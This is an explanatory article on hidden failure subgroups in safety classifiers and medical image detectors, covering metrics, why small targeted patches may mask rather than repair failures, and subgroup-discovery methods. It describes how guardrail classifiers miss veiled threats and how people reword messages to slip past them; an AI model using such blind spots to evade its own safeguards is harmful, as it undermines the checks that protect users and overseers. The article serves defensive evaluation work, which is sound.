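# Hidden failure subgroups in safety classifiers and whether small targeted patches fix them

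## Safety classifiers, hidden subgroups and what counts as a repair

A safety classifier is a machine learning model that labels text, images or conversations as harmful or harmless, often with a category such as violence or self-harm. Online platforms use them to moderate what people post. AI developers use them as guardrails, which screen the inputs and outputs of a deployed language model. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on every request to its models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and a less capable model may answer the requests they flag. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone because of its safeguards.

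Developers mostly judge a classifier by its average performance on a test set, which can look good even when the classifier misses most of one rare kind of harm. This can happen because a single label covers very different cases. "Threat" covers both an explicit promise to kill someone and a remark such as "It would be a shame if something happened to your daughter on her way to school", which contains no violent word. A subgroup, often called a "slice" in the literature, is a set of cases within one label that share a meaningful property. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term hidden stratification for the presence of unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently. A hidden failure subgroup is one with a high error rate that the average score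 does not reveal.

Once someone notices such a failure, the developer usually applies a targeted patch by adding a few curated examples of the missed kind to the training data. The classifier then tends to classify the known examples correctly. It takes more work to find out whether it now handles the whole subgroup and what else has changed.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most safety classifiers give each message a score between 0 and 1 and flag the message when its score reaches a threshold. A guardrail built on a language model can get this score from the model's prediction of the next word. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a guardrail platform, the model must answer "safe" or "unsafe" for each message. It assigns each of these two words a raw number, and the softmax function turns the numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The guardrail uses the probability of "unsafe"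 as the score.

A classifier can miss a harmful message (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Lowering the score threshold for flagging a message reduces misses but adds false flags, and raising it does the reverse. Many developers use 0.5, which *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages, criticises as often suboptimal. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two more deliberate ways to set the threshold. One is to choose the value that best balances catching harmful cases against leaving harmless ones alone. The other is to use the lowest score among all known harmful examples, so that the classifier misses none of them. The classifier may still miss kinds of harm absent from those examples, since these may score lower.

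Developers tolerate different rates of false positives. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) notes that production guardrails run at a small false positive rate to avoid blocking legitimate traffic. But for the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic tuned its safeguards conservatively, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

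### A worked example

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Twenty of the harmful ones are threats veiled as concern, like the remark about the daughter. The classifier catches 95% of the other 980 harmful messages, which makes 931, but only 20% of the veiled threats, which makes 4. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 harmless messages. A confusion table sets the true labels against the classifier's decisions:

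| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,925 | 98,075 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches, here 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, 990 of 99,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 935 of 1,925, or 48.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), or 63.9%.

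The precision may look low for a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless message in a hundred, but precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real traffic that is harmful. With recall R, false positive rate F and base rate π, precision equals πR / (πR + (1 − π)F). The same classifier would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set that is half harmful, and 8.6% where one message in a thousand is harmful. To account for this, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that try to predict unethical actions, computes precision at a base rate of 8%, as a stand-in for real use.

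None of these figures shows the classifier's failure on veiled threats. A classifier with a recall of 93.5% on every kind of harm would produce exactly the same figures. If a developer fixed the classifier so that it caught all twenty veiled threats, overall recall would rise only to 95.1% and F1 to 64.7%. Catching sixteen more harmful messages of any other kind, perhaps much easier ones, would produce the same improvement.

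Separate scores for each category help somewhat. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) averages F1 over 15 categories of harm, giving rare categories the same weight as common ones. But this requires someone to have labelled the category. If the twenty veiled threats sit in a category of 200 violent messages, and the classifier catches four of them and 95% of the other 180, recall for the category is 87.5%. The classifier then looks somewhat weak on the whole category, when it actually fails almost completely on a tenth of it.

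Another common summary is the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves through its whole range. The area does not depend on any single threshold, which is why *TWGuard* (2026), a guardrail adapted to a local linguistic context, reports it beside the other metrics. AUPRC can also be written as the average of the precisions obtained by setting the threshold at each harmful message's score in turn. Each harmful message counts equally in this average, so the sixteen missed threats carry 1.6% of the weight.

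Researchers often recommend AUPRC over AUROC for rare classes, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that it is not generally the better metric. They prove that correcting a ranking error among high scores raises AUPRC more than correcting one among low scores. Harmful messages that a classifier misses have low scores, so a developer who picks models by AUPRC has the least incentive to fix those misses.

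The developer could catch the sixteen missed threats by lowering the threshold, but the classifier could then flag many more harmless messages. If the missed threats score about 0.05 and a tenth of harmless messages score higher, the number of harmless messages flagged would rise from 990 to about 9,900.

### Why ordinary training passes over a rare subgroup

Training usually adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to minimise the average loss over all examples, where loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. This is called empirical risk minimisation, and *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) notes that it often leads to poor performance on minority subgroups. Each subgroup's mean loss counts towards the average in proportion to the subgroup's size, so the mean loss of a subgroup of 20 in 100,000 examples is multiplied by 0.0002.

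A small calculation shows how little that is. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A harmful message has a loss of about 3.0 at a score of 0.05 and about 0.05 at a score of 0.95. If the training data had the same make-up as the 100,000 messages, lifting all sixteen missed threats from 0.05 to 0.95 would cut the total loss by about 47. Suppose the same change also raises the score of every harmless message by a thousandth, say from 0.030 to 0.031. This adds only about 0.001 to the loss for each message, but about 100 across all 99,000. The total loss would rise, so the training procedure would reject the change.

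*Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same situation with a boundary that separates two large clusters well and has a low average loss, but puts two small clusters on the wrong side. Developers of safety classifiers rarely train on raw traffic, and they add far more harmful examples than occur naturally. This helps with the kinds of harm they thought to collect, but any other kind stays as rare as before or is missing altogether.

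### What to expect of a targeted patch

A typical patch begins with a report of a missed message. The developer collects or writes more messages like it, labels them, and trains the classifier on them, alone or together with older data. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, stress that developers who face a new safety problem may have only a few examples and cannot choose them. The patch is a repair if the classifier also handles new cases of the same kind correctly and its other behaviour stays intact. If the classifier handles the known examples correctly but still fails on new ones, the patch has only masked the problem.

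There is a good argument that a few examples should be enough. The last layer of a neural network computes a weighted sum of features from earlier layers, and a useful feature may be present but have too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, make this case with photographs of birds. A network trained to tell water birds from land birds may rely on the background, because most water birds appear over water. They argue that such a network often still learns what the birds look like, so the developer only needs to retrain the last layer on a small set of images in which bird type and background are not correlated.

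A guardrail built on a large language model seems a promising candidate for this kind of correction, since the model's training data probably included many veiled threats from novels and court reports. Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* that small organisations could tune safety classifiers on small, targeted datasets and revise them within a day. They leave the language model unchanged and train only a short sequence of artificial tokens that is placed before each input.

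The examples may instead mostly teach the classifier their surface features. Many of thirty veiled threats from one developer may contain "it would be a shame", mention a relative, or be about the same length, and learning any of these features can lower the loss on those thirty. Some harmless messages have the same features. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open guardrail, lists words that appear in both harmful and legitimate texts. Its examples for arson include "accelerant" and "ignition point", which also occur in a fire investigator's report. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier reacting to figurative uses of words such as "charge" and "punish".

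A classifier's success on the kind of example used to patch it does not settle which expectation is right. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) raised this problem for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such a model may improve after training on a special set of examples because it has learned the general pattern, or because it has fitted the quirks of that set. The paper was a response to *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019), which had proposed training on a few difficult examples to diagnose why a model fails.

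Whether a patch works probably depends largely on which examples it contains. The small set in the bird example includes every combination of bird and background, so the background no longer helps predict the bird. A patch that contains only missed threats doesn't remove a misleading cue in this way. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs each harmful subcategory with harmless neighbours that share its vocabulary, so that the shared words no longer indicate whether a text is harmful.

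### Four tests of a patch

Passing the patched examples themselves is only a precondition. Four further tests help to tell repair from masking:

1. New cases of the same pattern: threats veiled as concern that played no part in the patch.
2. Related cases of a pattern not in the patch: threats veiled as compliments, such as "Lovely shop. Glass breaks so easily."
3. Harmless cases that resemble the patched ones: "I worry about your daughter crossing that road on her way to school."
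4. Ordinary traffic: a large sample of everyday messages, most of them unrelated to the patch.

Similar criteria exist elsewhere in machine learning. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, ask that a repaired network be correct on the known failures (efficacy) and on similar inputs (generalization), and behave as before on dissimilar ones (locality). *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists nearly the same three criteria for methods that change single facts in a language model. Locality doesn't cover harmless inputs that resemble the failures, such as a sincere worry about a child's walk to school, which is quite similar to the patched threats but should still pass. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) includes such inputs in its tests of patches that make language models refuse harmful requests. It checks harmful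 variants of the original request, harmless requests with the same structure, and harmless requests that reuse its key words.

New cases of the same pattern are informative only if they differ enough from the cases used to make the patch. If the same person or template produced both, a classifier can pass by relying on shared phrasing. Using different writers, victims and sentence forms makes the test stricter. The test also needs enough cases, which are hard to collect for a harm that makes up 0.02% of traffic.

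Evaluators can use related cases to measure how far a repair reaches. A patch that catches new threats veiled as concern but still misses threats veiled as compliments is a narrow repair, and calling it masking would be unfair. Deciding which cases count as "same" and which as "related" is partly a matter of judgement, so evaluators should do it before seeing the results.

Harmless look-alikes need their own test because ordinary traffic contains so few of them. Suppose 200 of the 99,000 harmless messages express sincere worry about someone's safety, and the patched classifier newly flags 100 of these. The overall false positive rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, which few people would notice. Yet the patch catches only sixteen more threats while adding 100 false flags, and it blocks half of the messages written out of real concern. Developers know about this risk; after the launch of Fable 5,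 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

Testing a patched classifier on ordinary traffic can reveal broader damage. When a developer trains a network further on a small set of failures, it can lose things it had learned from the original data, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call "drawdown". In the worked example, if recall on the other 980 harmful messages fell from 95% to 93%, the classifier would miss about twenty more of them, which is more than the sixteen extra messages a perfect patch would catch.

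A fair comparison also holds the false positive rate fixed. Training on a batch of harmful examples can raise scores for all kinds of messages, and the classifier then catches more veiled threats at the old threshold only because it flags more messages of every kind. The evaluator can correct for this by moving the threshold until the patched classifier again flags 1% of harmless messages. This requires graded scores, which some guardrails don't produce. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes one that writes out its reasoning before the verdict and gives nearly every message a score of zero or one, so moving the threshold barely changes which messages it flags.

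## Untreated collapsed lungs in chest X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied the term hidden stratification, which has its roots in genetics, to machine learning on medical images. Their best-known example is a detector for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. The team used an existing neural network for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain, so the team could score the two groups separately.

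The team measured the detector's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that it gives a random X-ray with a pneumothorax a higher score than a random one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. The detector's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one. The overall figure mostly reflected the easier group, because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. Even when the threshold was so low that the detector flagged half of all negative X-rays, it missed 15% of the pneumothoraces without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one.

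A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is at almost no further risk from the pneumothorax. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, and radiologists often miss the small ones. The detector therefore worked best on the patients with the least need for it, and a regulator who saw only the overall score would not know this. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon illustrate the danger with an imaginary cancer detector that finds 95% of cancers, the same share as doctors do. If 5% of cancers are of an aggressive type, the detector could miss all of them and still reach 95%.

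The same problem appeared in a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity (recall) was 0.981 on all 643 fractures, but 0.900 on the 38 subtle ones and 0.911 on the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. These figures imply that the detector missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical, although cervical fractures were only 13% of the total.

### Four causes, and whether a few examples could cure them

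Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found evidence for rarity, bad labels, subtle features and misleading correlates as causes of such failures. They did not test targeted patches, so what follows about patches is inference.

To test the effect of rarity, they used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 photographs in 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. They removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the broad class, marine mammals, fell only from 69% to 65%. Adding examples is the most direct fix for rarity, but the team had removed several hundred dolphins. A handful of new ones would probably make up for them only if the network had learned most of the useful features from other images. Rarity also doesn't explain everything, since the hip fracture detector found 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, which were rarer than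 cervical ones.

Radiologists labeled the bone X-rays in the MURA dataset as normal or abnormal during routine work, and some of the labels were wrong. They marked only 60% of images with degenerative joint disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures and 85% of images with metal implants. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 on degenerative disease and 0.98 on metal implants, although degenerative disease was the most common of the three and metal implants the rarest. Degenerative disease is also hard to see, so the labels may only partly explain the lower AUC. In a CIFAR-100 experiment that isolated the effect of bad labels, assigning random labels to a quarter of the mountain images cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%.

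A small patch would do little here. If 400 of 1,000 training images of a disease carry the wrong label, adding 30 correctly labeled images reduces the share of wrong labels from 40% to 38.8%. The network might learn those 30 and keep misclassifying the rest, which would mask the failure without fixing it. The developer needs to correct the old labels, including those in the test set.

Whether a few added examples can fix failures on a subtle feature depends largely on whether the network can still detect it. If the earlier layers respond to a fine fracture line but the last layer gives that response too little weight, a few examples could be enough, especially alongside very similar X-rays of intact bones. But networks often work on shrunken images, and if shrinking has erased the line, more examples won't help.

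The chest tube is a misleading correlate of the diagnosis, and a patch would have to weaken that link, which can take many images. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) used 2,379 X-rays with a pneumothorax, of which 1,753 showed a chest tube, and 2,379 without a pneumothorax, of which 266 showed one. To make tubes equally common in both classes, a developer would have to add either about 13,300 X-rays that show a pneumothorax but no tube, or about 1,500 of those and 1,500 that show a tube but no pneumothorax. A small patch might still work if the developer retrained part of the network on only a balanced set, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with images of birds.

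### Three ways to find a hidden subgroup

In schema completion, experts list the subclasses in advance and label the test set with them. The hip and bone results came from this method. It misses any subclass the experts did not think of, and a new treatment or disease can make the list out of date. Testing a complete list also takes a lot of data. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a set of skin images with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, and note that adequate test sets for every subtype would require more data than the training set holds. They propose testing only the subgroups that are medically dangerous and that the model is likely to get wrong, such as pneumothoraces without a tube.

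Once someone has named a subgroup, labelling it now takes less work. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent designed a chest-drain detector that took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card. The detector found every drain in a held-out test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%, and then labelled the remaining images. Some of those labels may be wrong, since nobody checked them by hand.

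In error auditing, the method that exposed the drain problem, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for something they have in common. This can reveal subgroups nobody expected, but only if the expert can see the pattern and the sample contains enough cases of it. A subgroup that accounts for one miss in a hundred would appear about once in a sample of 100 misses and would look like an isolated mistake.

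In the third method, algorithmic measurement, a program searches for the subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering, which places k centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps. They applied it to the features the network computes just before its final scores, separately for each class and with k from 2 to 5. For each k, they took the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart. The table gives the share of each known subgroup in the two clusters.

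| Class and subgroup | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax: with drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Carnivores: bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Outdoor scenes: forests | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| Household objects: lamps | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Abnormal bones: metal | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal bones: degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

The clusters separated the drain cases well, and someone who looked at a few dozen images from each would probably have noticed the drains. The method failed on the bone X-rays because both clusters contained similar shares of each subgroup. Clustering can only separate cases that the network's features already separate, and a person still has to work out what a cluster has in common. The minimum of 100 images also rules out very small subgroups, such as the twenty veiled threats in the worked example. The team called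 their method a first attempt. Later discovery algorithms are more elaborate, and the one in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni and Dunnmon, 2020) raised accuracy on the worst subclass by up to 15 points without subclass labels.

### Attempts to repair the drain failure

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tried to remove the dependence on drains by training a detector with outlines of the collapsed area. The training set had 3,993 pneumothoraces, all outlined, and about 71,000 negative X-rays. An earlier version of the detector had outlines for only 47% of its positive images. On X-rays from a Munich hospital, the AUC for one-sided pneumothoraces rose from 0.601 to 0.831 without a drain and from 0.767 to 0.892 with one. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.166 to 0.061.

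The repair was substantial but incomplete, and it took thousands of examples. The dependence on tubes remained strongest for pneumothoraces under one centimetre, possibly because the annotators could outline only the larger ones in this group. How much the outlines contributed is unclear, because the new version was also trained on images from additional hospitals, including a small share from the hospital that supplied the test set.

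Newer models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested eight foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. They first kept each network fixed and trained only a final layer. On the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, sensitivity was between 0.84 and 0.97 with a chest tube, but only between 0.44 and 0.58 without one. When they retrained the whole networks, only two of the eight improved significantly on the tube-free cases, to 0.59 and 0.72. One of these two, Ark+, had an overall AUC of 0.96. Each training run included roughly 400 tube-free pneumothoraces of all sizes, so even a few hundred examples did not fix the failure.

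Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that the fault lies less in the network's features than in how it turns them into scores. They trained a network on data in which most pneumothoraces had a drain and most other images had none. They then tested whether it could distinguish pneumothoraces without a drain from drains without a pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. Rescaling the scores separately for images with and without a drain, to correct for how common pneumothorax had been in each group in the training data, raised the AUC to 0.73 without retraining the network. Retraining the last layer on a small balanced set, the method from the bird photographs, reached only 0.45.

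Rescaling reduced the AUC for distinguishing pneumothoraces with a drain from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, from 0.995 to 0.73. The method also requires knowing whether each new image shows a drain. Rescaling all drain-free images together normally leaves their order unchanged, so it can't make an untreated pneumothorax easier to tell from a healthy lung without a drain. It mainly stops the detector from ranking treated patients above untreated ones. The test set contained only 100 images, so the exact figures are uncertain.

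### Recent searches for other subgroups

Hospital records often omit differences that affect a model's accuracy. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector for enlarged hearts on 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups of test images defined by recorded properties such as age, sex and type of view, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 subgroups found by a clustering algorithm. Sensitivity across those 15 subgroups ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. Some subgroups remained unexplained, including two that had similar recorded properties but differed by 6 points in accuracy.

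One weak subgroup contained many patients with pacemakers. The team retrained the detector with a method that minimises the error of the worst subgroup. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positives and negatives classified correctly, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images were labelled for pacemakers, so the 3.2-point gain could be due to chance.

*Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also found that groups based on an image's appearance correspond only weakly to age, sex and skin type. But training for even performance across the appearance groups also helped demographic groups. With the best training method, the average AUC of the worst-off demographic group rose from 0.851 to 0.869.

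*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method for hospitals where the records are missing. CAPRA predicts properties such as age bracket or image quality from the image itself, then corrects the confidence of these predictions using a small set of images with real records. It gives property k the weight u<sub>k</sub>Δ<sub>k</sub> / Σu<sub>j</sub>Δ<sub>j</sub>, where u is the reliability of the predictions and Δ is the gap in the classifier's performance between groups. Retraining concentrates on properties with a high weight. CAPRA exposed a gap of 18.2 points between age groups on retinal images and one of 50.3 points between body locations on skin images.

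Combined with five training methods on three datasets, CAPRA raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was last-layer retraining on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%. Like schema completion, CAPRA has the weakness of covering only properties that someone has chosen. The properties chosen for chest X-rays were sex, age and two aspects of the camera's position, so the audit would not have covered drains.

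### From X-rays to harmful messages

All four causes can affect a safety classifier. An explicit slur or a promise to kill may be the equivalent of the chest drain, because it is easy to detect and common among the labelled examples of harm. A simple keyword filter may already catch messages with such words, so the classifier matters most for harmful messages without them. As with drains, a balanced patch would need both veiled threats and harmless messages that contain violent words.

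Error auditing is harder to transfer to safety classifiers. In the worked example, 16 of the 65 missed messages were veiled threats, and someone who read all 65 would probably notice the pattern. But this requires a labelled test set. In live traffic, nobody knows which of the 98,075 unflagged messages are the 65 misses. Doctors may discover a missed pneumothorax when the patient gets worse, but a developer may never learn of a missed threat unless the recipient reports it.

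Medicine also has no real counterpart to people who reword threats to get past a classifier. They may settle on whatever wording gets through, so a rare subgroup can become common within weeks, and a patch that worked on the old wording may fail on the new one. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests after a patch, using messages written since then.

Definitions of harm are also less stable than diagnoses. Whether a lung has collapsed is a physical fact, even if one X-ray isn't always enough to tell, but whether a remark counts as a threat depends on the people involved and the platform's rules. When those rules change, labels that were correct become wrong. The developer then faces the same problem as with the bone X-rays, because the few new examples are far outnumbered by old ones that contradict them.

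## Finding subgroups automatically in toxic-comment data

Someone who reads 65 missed messages can spot a pattern among them, but a large moderation dataset may contain thousands of errors. Discovery algorithms sort such errors into groups before anyone reads them. They usually work on a validation set, which consists of labelled cases that played no part in training, and most follow roughly the same steps:

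1. Embed each case. A neural network turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together.
2. Group the cases by their embeddings, and often also by their true labels and the classifier's decisions.
3. Rank the groups by error rate.
4. Describe the worst groups in words, so that a developer can collect more cases of the same kind.

The k-means search on chest X-rays was a simple version of the first three steps and left the description to a person.

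### Domino's mixture model

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presented a method that can also name the groups it finds. For photographs, it uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images and text together so that a picture and its description get similar embeddings.

Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every case comes from one of k hidden groups. Group j has a size p<sub>j</sub> and a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings with mean μ<sub>j</sub> and covariance Σ<sub>j</sub>. It also has a probability P<sub>j</sub>(y) for each true label y and a probability Q<sub>j</sub>(ŷ) for each decision ŷ of the classifier. For a case with embedding z, the model computes

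Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> · N(z; μ<sub>j</sub>, Σ<sub>j</sub>) · P<sub>j</sub>(y)<sup>γ</sup> · Q<sub>j</sub>(ŷ)<sup>γ</sup>

where N is the density of the normal distribution. The fitting procedure looks for the values that make the sum of the logarithms of this quantity over all cases as large as possible. It alternates between estimating how likely each case is to belong to each group and updating the groups to match.

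The exponent γ sets how much the labels and decisions count compared with the embedding. Suppose there are two equally large groups of threats. The classifier marks 90% of group A as harmless but only 5% of group B, and one missed threat has an embedding that is 20 times as likely in group B as in group A. At γ = 0, only the embedding counts, so the odds are 20 to 1 for B. At γ = 1, the classifier's decision multiplies the odds for A by 0.90/0.05 = 18, which leaves B slightly ahead. At γ = 2, the factor is 18² = 324, and the odds are about 16 to 1 for A. A high γ therefore produces groups with very uniform errors, but their members may have less in common otherwise.

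To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. This removes what the group shares with the class as a whole. Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the remainder.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had at least one known failing subgroup. They produced the failures by making the subgroup rare, giving it wrong labels, tying the class to a misleading correlate or simulating a classifier that failed on it. Domino identified 36% of these subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top phrase was the subgroup's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure. Since Domino missed almost two thirds of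 the failing subgroups, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a classifier has no hidden failure subgroup. The team warns that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

### Spotlight's search for one bad region

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one region of high loss at a time instead of dividing up the whole dataset. They use the embeddings from the classifier's own last hidden layer. A spotlight with centre μ and narrowness τ gives a case with embedding x<sub>i</sub> the weight

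k<sub>i</sub> = max(1 − τ‖x<sub>i</sub> − μ‖², 0)

so a case at the centre has weight 1 and distant cases have weight 0. The algorithm moves and narrows the spotlight to maximise the weighted average loss, Σk<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub> / Σk<sub>i</sub>, while keeping the total weight Σk<sub>i</sub> above a minimum S. Without this minimum, the spotlight could shrink to the single worst case. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the cases it has already covered and starts again.

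The team tried this on a sentiment classifier and 20,000 Amazon reviews. The first spotlight fell on reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently judged negative because it had learned only from English sentences. Others fell on long-winded reviews of novels and on complaints about customer service. But most of the individual reviews with the highest losses had the wrong label, such as a four- or five-star rating on a complaint about wasted money. A developer who had read only those would probably have found bad labels and overlooked the Spanish reviews.

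Spotlight is less suited to very small subgroups. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data, saw no common theme in the smallest regions, and settled on 5% for text. In the worked example, 5% of the 100,000 messages is 5,000, and the twenty veiled threats would be hard to notice among them. Searching only the 1,000 harmful messages would help, but a 5% spotlight would still contain 50 messages, at least 30 of which would not be veiled threats.

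### Asking a person about selected comments

Domino and Spotlight involve a person only at the end. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used a person's answers to guide the search. They tested this on the Jigsaw dataset, a public collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, using the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 8B as embeddings.

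A person first marks a few comments as inside or outside a subgroup. A small model, separate from the toxicity classifier, learns from these marks to predict which other comments belong. The algorithm then selects a comment for the person to judge, adds the answer to the training data and repeats the process until it reaches a set number of questions. Under the "least confidence" rule, it selects the comment whose membership is least certain. An answer about a comment with a 52% probability of belonging is likely to be more informative than one about a comment with a 99% probability. The experiments used labels already in the dataset instead of a person's answers.

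A few hundred labels were enough to accurately detect subgroups based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians. Detection of subgroups based on reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that comments in the identity subgroups share vocabulary, while those in the reaction subgroups are more varied. Two comments on opposite sides of an argument may both provoke disagreement without sharing any distinctive words. Veiled threats may fall somewhere in between, since they often share a form but not a subject.

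For "disagree", the team compared the raw embedding from the language model's second-to-last layer with features from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses a model's activity as a small number of active features from a very large set. Researchers use such features because many of them correspond to recognisable concepts. The team tried both kinds of features with a small neural network and with a support vector machine, a simpler model that separates two classes with a flat boundary.

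| Features | Model | Best accuracy on "disagree" | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Raw embeddings | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The sparse features helped the simpler model, which reached a higher accuracy with less than a third of the labels, but they did not help the neural network. Rules that selected comments the model was uncertain about needed fewer labels than random selection or rules that aimed for a varied sample.

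The best result used only 2% of the available labels, but a developer may not be able to match it. The table gives the highest test accuracy that each combination reached at any point, and someone without a large labelled test set wouldn't know when to stop. The neural network also needed careful tuning, which normally takes more labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of the test comments belong to "disagree", so it is hard to judge how good 85.8% is. It is a respectable result if half of them belong, but if only 15% do, a model that always predicts "no" would score 85%.

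The experiments measure how efficiently an algorithm can find other members of an already defined subgroup. The team did not discover any unknown subgroups or retrain a toxicity classifier to see whether the extra labels would help fix it. The method could still be useful after a user reports a veiled threat, because the developer then needs similar messages to build and test a patch. The reported message also gives the algorithm a first example, which a random sample might not contain. If only 0.2% of 12,504 comments belonged to a subgroup, a random starting sample of 250 would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

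### Turning descriptions into training examples

Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, went further and used error groups to improve the classifier. Their classifiers sorted short questions by type, news articles by topic, and tweets about COVID-19 by sentiment. None of these tasks involved detecting harm.

DISCERN groups validation cases by their embeddings, typically into clusters of 10 to 60, and keeps the clusters whose error rate is above the classifier's average. A language model then writes a one-line description of each cluster, and a second language model checks which cases inside and outside the cluster fit the description. The first model revises its description until it fits more than 80% of the cases inside and less than 20% of those outside, or five rounds have passed. For clusters whose descriptions meet both thresholds, a language model writes new training examples from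 the description and some of the original cases.

Menon and Srivastava compared this with generating examples from the original cases alone. The table shows accuracy before and after adding 1,000 generated examples to the training data of two classifiers, DistilBERT and the larger RoBERTa.

| Classifier and data | Before | Cases only | Cases and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, questions | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
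| DistilBERT, news | 75.8% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| DistilBERT, COVID tweets | 47.7% | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa, questions | 70.9% | 85.3% | 88.5% |
| RoBERTa, news | 41.2% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
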